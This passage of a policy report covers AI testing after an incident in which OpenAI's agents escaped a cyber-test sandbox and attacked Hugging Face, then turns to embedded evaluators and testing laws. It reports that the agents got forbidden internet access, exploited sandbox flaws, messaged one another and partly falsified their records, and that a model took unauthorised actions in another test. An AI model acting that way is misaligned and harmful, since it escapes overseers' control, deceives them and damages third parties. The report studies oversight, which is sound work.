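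OpenAI's changes mostly concern its own research. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It has prohibited internet access for high-risk work, apart from a restricted service for specific needs, and is building a way to halt a test across the whole company. In addition to its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, it is defining who must respond when a model misbehaves and who can stop or restart a run.

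OpenAI's published plan does not set similar conditions for tests that external evaluators run in their own environments. This is a significant gap because Irregular and UK AISI both test OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's exercise. OpenAI may impose such conditions privately, but outsiders can't compare them with Anthropic's.

UK AISI adopted rules much like Anthropic's. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and the institute is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to run cyber tests securely.

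All these rules are voluntary, and the organisations that wrote them judge their own compliance. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said that errors of this kind with testing partners were unacceptable and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents.

### California's lawsuit

State officials focused on OpenAI. In August, 15 states wrote to the company and argued that it had run an experimental model without adequate safeguards or oversight. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "released" the model, which is misleading because the company was testing it internally and did not plan to offer it to the public.

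California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without proper safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result.

OpenAI's own reports contain much of the evidence for this claim. Its staff saw agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in June, and restarted cyber tests in July without the monitoring OpenAI used elsewhere. Not For Private Gain also quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

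According to OpenAI's published account, the company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. It also maintains that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know what the message board meant. If so, this weakens the charge that OpenAI knowingly took the risk but strengthens the charge that supervision was poor, because the warning signs did not reach the people who needed them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of those signs could have led it to act sooner.

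The published evidence that OpenAI could have stopped the tests in time is stronger than the evidence that anyone there expected an attack on another company. The outside investigation can't settle the matter because its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

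## Outside evaluators inside the laboratories, September to December 2026

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reached OpenAI only after the attack had ended, and they worked mostly from records the company had selected. Embedded evaluators, who are present while models are in training, might notice such a problem earlier. Apollo Research argued on September 29, 2026, that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. By then, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised close to that level of access.

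### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his promise on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that urged the industry to slow down. He proposed three steps, and embedding evaluators was the only one Anthropic could take alone. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that every frontier developer would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Amodei thought evaluators could check a company's conduct "at the level of nuts and bolts".

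The essay specified that evaluators would have a desk, an access badge, a company computer and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could speak directly to employees and publish key findings "without editorial control", a phrase quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors work beside the bank's own staff.

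Sam Altman promised in a post on X the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. People later held him to the phrase "employee-like access". Days after the post, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence". It also wanted each company and evaluator to agree on scope and access before testing began. An employee who notices something odd can often follow it up, whereas an evaluator with an agreed scope may have to ask first. Much of the later dispute about OpenAI's agreements was about this difference.

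### The open letter

On September 18, the industry group behind AEF-1 published an open letter to pin down what embedding should mean. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) at first, and more than 200 had signed by mid-October. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models. All of them signed in a personal capacity. The letter has five conditions:

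1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier developer owns or governs them or gives them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak promptly and freely to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
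4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. They can talk to relevant staff candidly and one-to-one. The only exceptions protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

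The signatories wanted evaluators to examine the company's practices and serious incidents as well as its models. They also saw embedding as an addition to, not a replacement for, public transparency and wider access for researchers.

Two problems remain even if a company meets all five conditions. The third condition allows redactions to protect intellectual property, but information about how a company improves its models can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. The letter also lets the company choose its evaluators. Amodei's comparison with banking fails here, because a bank does not choose its supervisors and cannot refuse to have them back.

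### The pilot at OpenAI

Outsiders had already worked inside both companies on a small scale. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A similar exercise at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11. It began on the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it overlapped with METR's separate investigation of that attack.

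METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises". They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards in use, but the evaluators did not verify the fixes.

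OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and METR and Redwood published a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the exercise ended. They had agreed to publish nothing beyond the summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private, because an attacker or a misbehaving agent could use them to evade a monitor. But this doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say that something was missing. When METR reviewed gpt-oss, it disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI had asked it to cut some material. Without such notes, readers can't tell a lightly edited summary from a heavily edited one. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The pilot was probably more useful to OpenAI as a security exercise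 than to the public as oversight.

### The negotiations over publication

Reporting soon cast doubt on both promises of editorial freedom. In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5, according to the story carried by The Indian Express. One of the two said Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have shifted by October 8.

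The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work, but this could make staff less willing to speak frankly. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which could be awkward for METR because it works with both companies. The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed that they had not reached anything sensitive.

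Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of the METR and Redwood pilot, which became public about a week later, were stricter. OpenAI may have changed its practice after the summer, but the pilot is a reason to check each agreement's terms rather than rely on a company's general description.

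On October 14, METR proposed its own terms. It wanted developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

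METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR considers a redaction unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms deliver most of what Amodei promised in September and give METR much more freedom than it had in the OpenAI pilot.

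So far, however, METR is the only evaluator with such terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

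SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio has a rule against removing unfavourable findings, and the first-tier terms are compatible with it only as long as Anthropic never refuses approval because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

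In September, Anthropic called Faculty, Accenture's AI business, its first embedded evaluator, but in October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects evaluators to be competent and independent, so they can't hold its shares or take its funding. Faculty's independence also depends on how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic, because the open letter's first condition excludes evaluators with significant commercial ties. Hugging Face was also in talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

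Another criticism is that METR's team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's experience at OpenAI supports his point, since three investigators there had to leave most of the reading to an AI model. Six people with desks and passes can do much more than three visitors, but they still have to leave some material unread.

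Embedding an outside evaluator also does not oblige Anthropic to admit others. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in the same month as Amodei's essay. A company can therefore give unusual access to an evaluator it has chosen while refusing a government institute with different expertise.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On November 5, METR published a separate investigation into how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed that this work had started well before the embedding programme and was not part of it. The investigation is still useful evidence of how Anthropic treats an evaluator who has seen sensitive data.

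METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

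These findings were awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that sentence, which is good evidence that the company did not cut everything that embarrassed it.

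But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is serious, and it applies to few ordinary trade secrets. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the same redactions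 and decided on them itself. Letting a second evaluator read the unredacted report would reassure outsiders without revealing the details to rivals.

Anthropic might not be able to make the same cuts to a report by METR's embedded team. The categories of removable material it announced in October include customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture. An explanation of what is speeding up the company's research does not clearly fall into any of these. If Anthropic applies the categories strictly, the embedded team should be able to publish evidence that the earlier investigators could not.

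### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The first phase focuses on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its assignment.

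**Apollo** has the most fully described agreement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

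This follows the approach in Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a framework it published that autumn for "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". In a claim-based assessment, the evaluator tests a specific statement about the developer's models, so readers can see what the verdict covers, but a danger that nobody has turned into a claim may be missed. Before the summer of 2026, probably few people would have thought to test the claim that agents in a cyber test do not send one another messages.

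In the first stage, Apollo can examine selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, test results and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

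Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

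This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning in a meeting, there may be no document to prove it, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing required "employee-equivalent access", and the agreement it accepted gives it much less.

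**METR** will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations have not settled the scope of that assessment.

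OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, according to thezvi, asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. It had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". The narrower scope matters because METR's agreement covers only one training run, while California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo's claim about internal use might reveal some of the other incidents, but only those in which a model was trying to subvert its developer.

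**Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. OpenAI will provide selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from its safety cases, and will let Transluce talk to approved researchers. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model, which system cards usually omit.

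**Goodfire** will use its tools to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. This looks more like contract work than an outside check, but it may be valuable safety research. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, although it may still want OpenAI as a customer.

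The table compares these agreements, and Anthropic's with METR, against the open letter's conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI's four agreements | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic can't veto findings |
| Several organisations and kinds of expertise | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards | One organisation; others have less access |
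| Transparency and limited redactions | Apollo can explain redactions but needs confirmation of what staff tell it; Transluce can't publish on internal models | Redactions only in set categories, and METR can object publicly |
| Protection from retaliation | No specific protection announced | No specific protection announced |
| Access like a senior employee's | Selected models, data and staff | Close to that of risk assessment teams, but without model architecture |

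OpenAI does better on the second condition because it has brought in four organisations at once, although none of them is examining biological or cyber risks in this phase. Anthropic does better on access and publication, but it bars evaluators from seeing model architecture. The letter's exceptions don't cover that restriction, since they apply only to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

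### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics said the agreements fell short of what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An approved list of contacts is therefore a serious restriction, because evaluators can ask to speak to someone else only if they know whom to ask for. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

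A more basic complaint, raised by thezvi, is that none of OpenAI's four assignments includes the job Amodei gave evaluators in his essay, which was to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Apollo could conclude that a model shows no sign of subversion without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the model properly. In the same article, thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise.

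OpenAI answered that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

OpenAI is right that no binding standard exists, but the open letter had proposed detailed minimum conditions two months earlier. Even without an industry standard, anyone could judge whether access that excludes Slack and most colleagues is "employee-like". Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced a month before, showed that a frontier developer could offer more.

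The stronger defence of OpenAI is that the work is worthwhile in itself. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, called the agreements reasonable collaborations, and even thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators. A narrow assignment also has some advantages, since Apollo, with six people and four months, is more likely to answer four stated questions than to audit a whole company. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a fair test of Altman's promise is whether later agreements let evaluators follow evidence beyond the original scope.

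### The dismissal of three safety staff

OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi, the three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

According to a second-hand account by thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what they shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited it. Public information does not show whether they broke a legitimate confidentiality rule or were dismissed for being too helpful to investigators.

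The three former employees considered the terms of the November agreements unacceptable and said that such a structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have that level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

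All three had seen how OpenAI deals with outsiders, though they also had a recent grievance against the company. The announced terms support their claim that access falls short, but their claim about OpenAI's motives is harder to check. The company may have intended to withdraw the promise, or Altman may have made it before anyone had worked out how to protect confidential information.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from talking. An employee on Apollo's approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outside collaborators, and may decide to say as little as possible. The open letter calls for candid conversations with staff and for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but not for protecting the staff who speak. Anthropic's encouragement to its employees to treat METR as colleagues helps, but it does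 not guarantee them protection.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's position is harder to assess. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's proposal soon after the essay appeared. Altman, by contrast, also announced a commitment for his own company. Google has also signed the White House accord, and METR lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have given it access and free use of models. None of this shows that an outside team has a desk at the company, can question its staff or can publish without its approval.

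According to Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unnamed outside groups that tested the model in 2025 wrote their reports independently, and the company's experts were available only to discuss methods and findings. But the groups' reports did not become public, which would not meet the open letter's third condition. To match Anthropic's arrangement with METR, Google DeepMind would have to name its evaluators, give them nearly the same access as an employee and let them publish their reports without its approval.

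## What governments and laws require, 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI could offer embedded evaluators such different terms because no law in force set any. In early December 2026, neither American nor British law required developers to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. The European Union came closest, with a voluntary code. Several American states had passed laws that affect testing, but some of the most important provisions had not yet taken effect.

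| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must test | Must an outsider take part? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Optional way of meeting binding duties | Every covered model, at least before it goes on the market | Yes, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Whatever its own framework provides for | No, but it must disclose how far outsiders took part | The public gets summaries; a state office gets confidential reports on internal use |
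| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Whatever its own framework provides for | Yes, in a yearly audit | The public, under rules on publishing audit reports |
| California, SB 813 | State criteria for verifiers due by January 1, 2028 | Nothing | No | The state gets yearly reports on verifiers' methods |
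| California, AB 1405 | Registry of auditors due by January 1, 2029 | Nothing | No | The audited company |
| US federal testing | Voluntary | Nothing | Government staff, if the developer agrees | The government |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can instead show compliance in another appropriate way. The code's testing section, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds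 of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

A developer that follows the chapter runs light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it has chosen and justified. It does a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

The developer must also bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for models already proven comparably safe and one for developers that cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that the comparison must be with a model that already complies with the code, and that it rests partly on benchmark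 scores.

Both exceptions could be broad. Two models with similar benchmark scores may differ in abilities that the benchmarks missed. The exception for unavailable evaluators depends on how many there are and how early the developer asks. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI abilities, said that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. A developer that asks late may find nobody free, so the breadth of this exception depends heavily on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts".

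The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and internal data such as activations (the signals inside the network as it runs). These go as far as white-box access, but they are only examples, and the AI Office need not use the definitions of levels AL1 to AL3 to interpret "appropriate" access.

NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as a recommendation. That is fair for developers in general, since they can decline to sign the code, but companies that sign it commit to more. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. These powers include demanding information, getting access to a model and recalling it. The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people for the work and recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

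### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. A model trained with less falls outside the definition, however capable it is. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

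Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company approaches a list of subjects, including how it uses outsiders to assess risks and safeguards, but the law does not prescribe any particular test. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which external evaluators took part. A company that used no external evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

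SB 53 affects testing mainly by making a company's own promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, makes outside input optional, so the company could use none without violating the framework. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

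California's government receives somewhat more information than the public. By default, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company every three months. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting in January 2027.

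Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. The incident might qualify, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test rather than a deception test, and some of them falsified parts of their records. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't learn from the state's records whether OpenAI filed one.

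SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with authority over the matter. This protection does not cover reports to external evaluators, so it does not apply to an engineer who confides in an embedded evaluator, even if the evaluator could understand the problem better than a public official.

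The law is stricter about redactions than some evaluators' contracts are. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The rule covers only a developer's own legally required documents, so it would not have helped METR and Redwood Research in their pilot at OpenAI.

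Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a profitable model. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could cost it more.

California considered a stronger check. A draft of the law required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without such verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The criticism is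 persuasive because the state must learn that a company broke its framework before it can sue, and the company holds most of the evidence.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

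The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers fund. They may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying their share of its costs. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so filing it is a form of registration, not approval of a model.

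New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits that was in earlier drafts of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois requires such audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to make AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The act also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

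*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. Their audits could expose broken promises that SB 53 leaves the state to discover. They will not expose a weak framework, because a company that promised little and did it would pass. The auditors also won't necessarily test a model themselves, since they could check compliance by confirming that the company's staff ran every test in the framework.

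The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced on July 29, would add audits in the state by requiring large developers to hire a verifier each year. The verifier would assess a developer's compliance, redactions and the truth of its public statements about catastrophic risk, and would see unredacted versions of the published documents and anything else reasonably necessary. The state office would decide how much access developers must give, and from 2029 developers could use only verifiers the office had accredited. Developers would no longer control two of the terms that evaluators have had to negotiate. The full reports would remain confidential, but the verifier would have to publish a summary within 60 days. The bill is only a proposal, and the state has already removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act once.

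### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on the evaluators themselves. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for bodies that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free of the assessed company's control. A verifier may accept payment from that company at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result.

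These criteria concern control over conclusions, but evaluators and developers have often disagreed about publication. Unless the agency also limits developers' redaction rights, such as OpenAI's right to redact METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the new status will not guarantee that the public hears what a verifier found.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The main legal incentive to use it is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission on AI standards and confirmed that developers need not hire a verifier. It still objected that a framework for one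 state was premature.

AB 1405 has more force, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible role at the company in the work being audited. They must report material gaps in the evidence and access they had. Anyone can report misconduct to the state agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry.

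Together, the two laws partly resemble the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January. But a covered audit must assess internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That probably includes a check on whether a company follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not SecureBio's biology questions or METR's software tasks, which measure what a model can do. The registry may therefore leave out much of the testing that developers cite when they release a model.

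Its independence rule, which bars auditors from having a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, could still affect embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Accenture, whose AI business Anthropic chose as an embedded evaluator, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to companies. If Accenture's work included a covered audit after 2028, the state could examine that relationship, which for now is left to the two companies.

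### Federal testing

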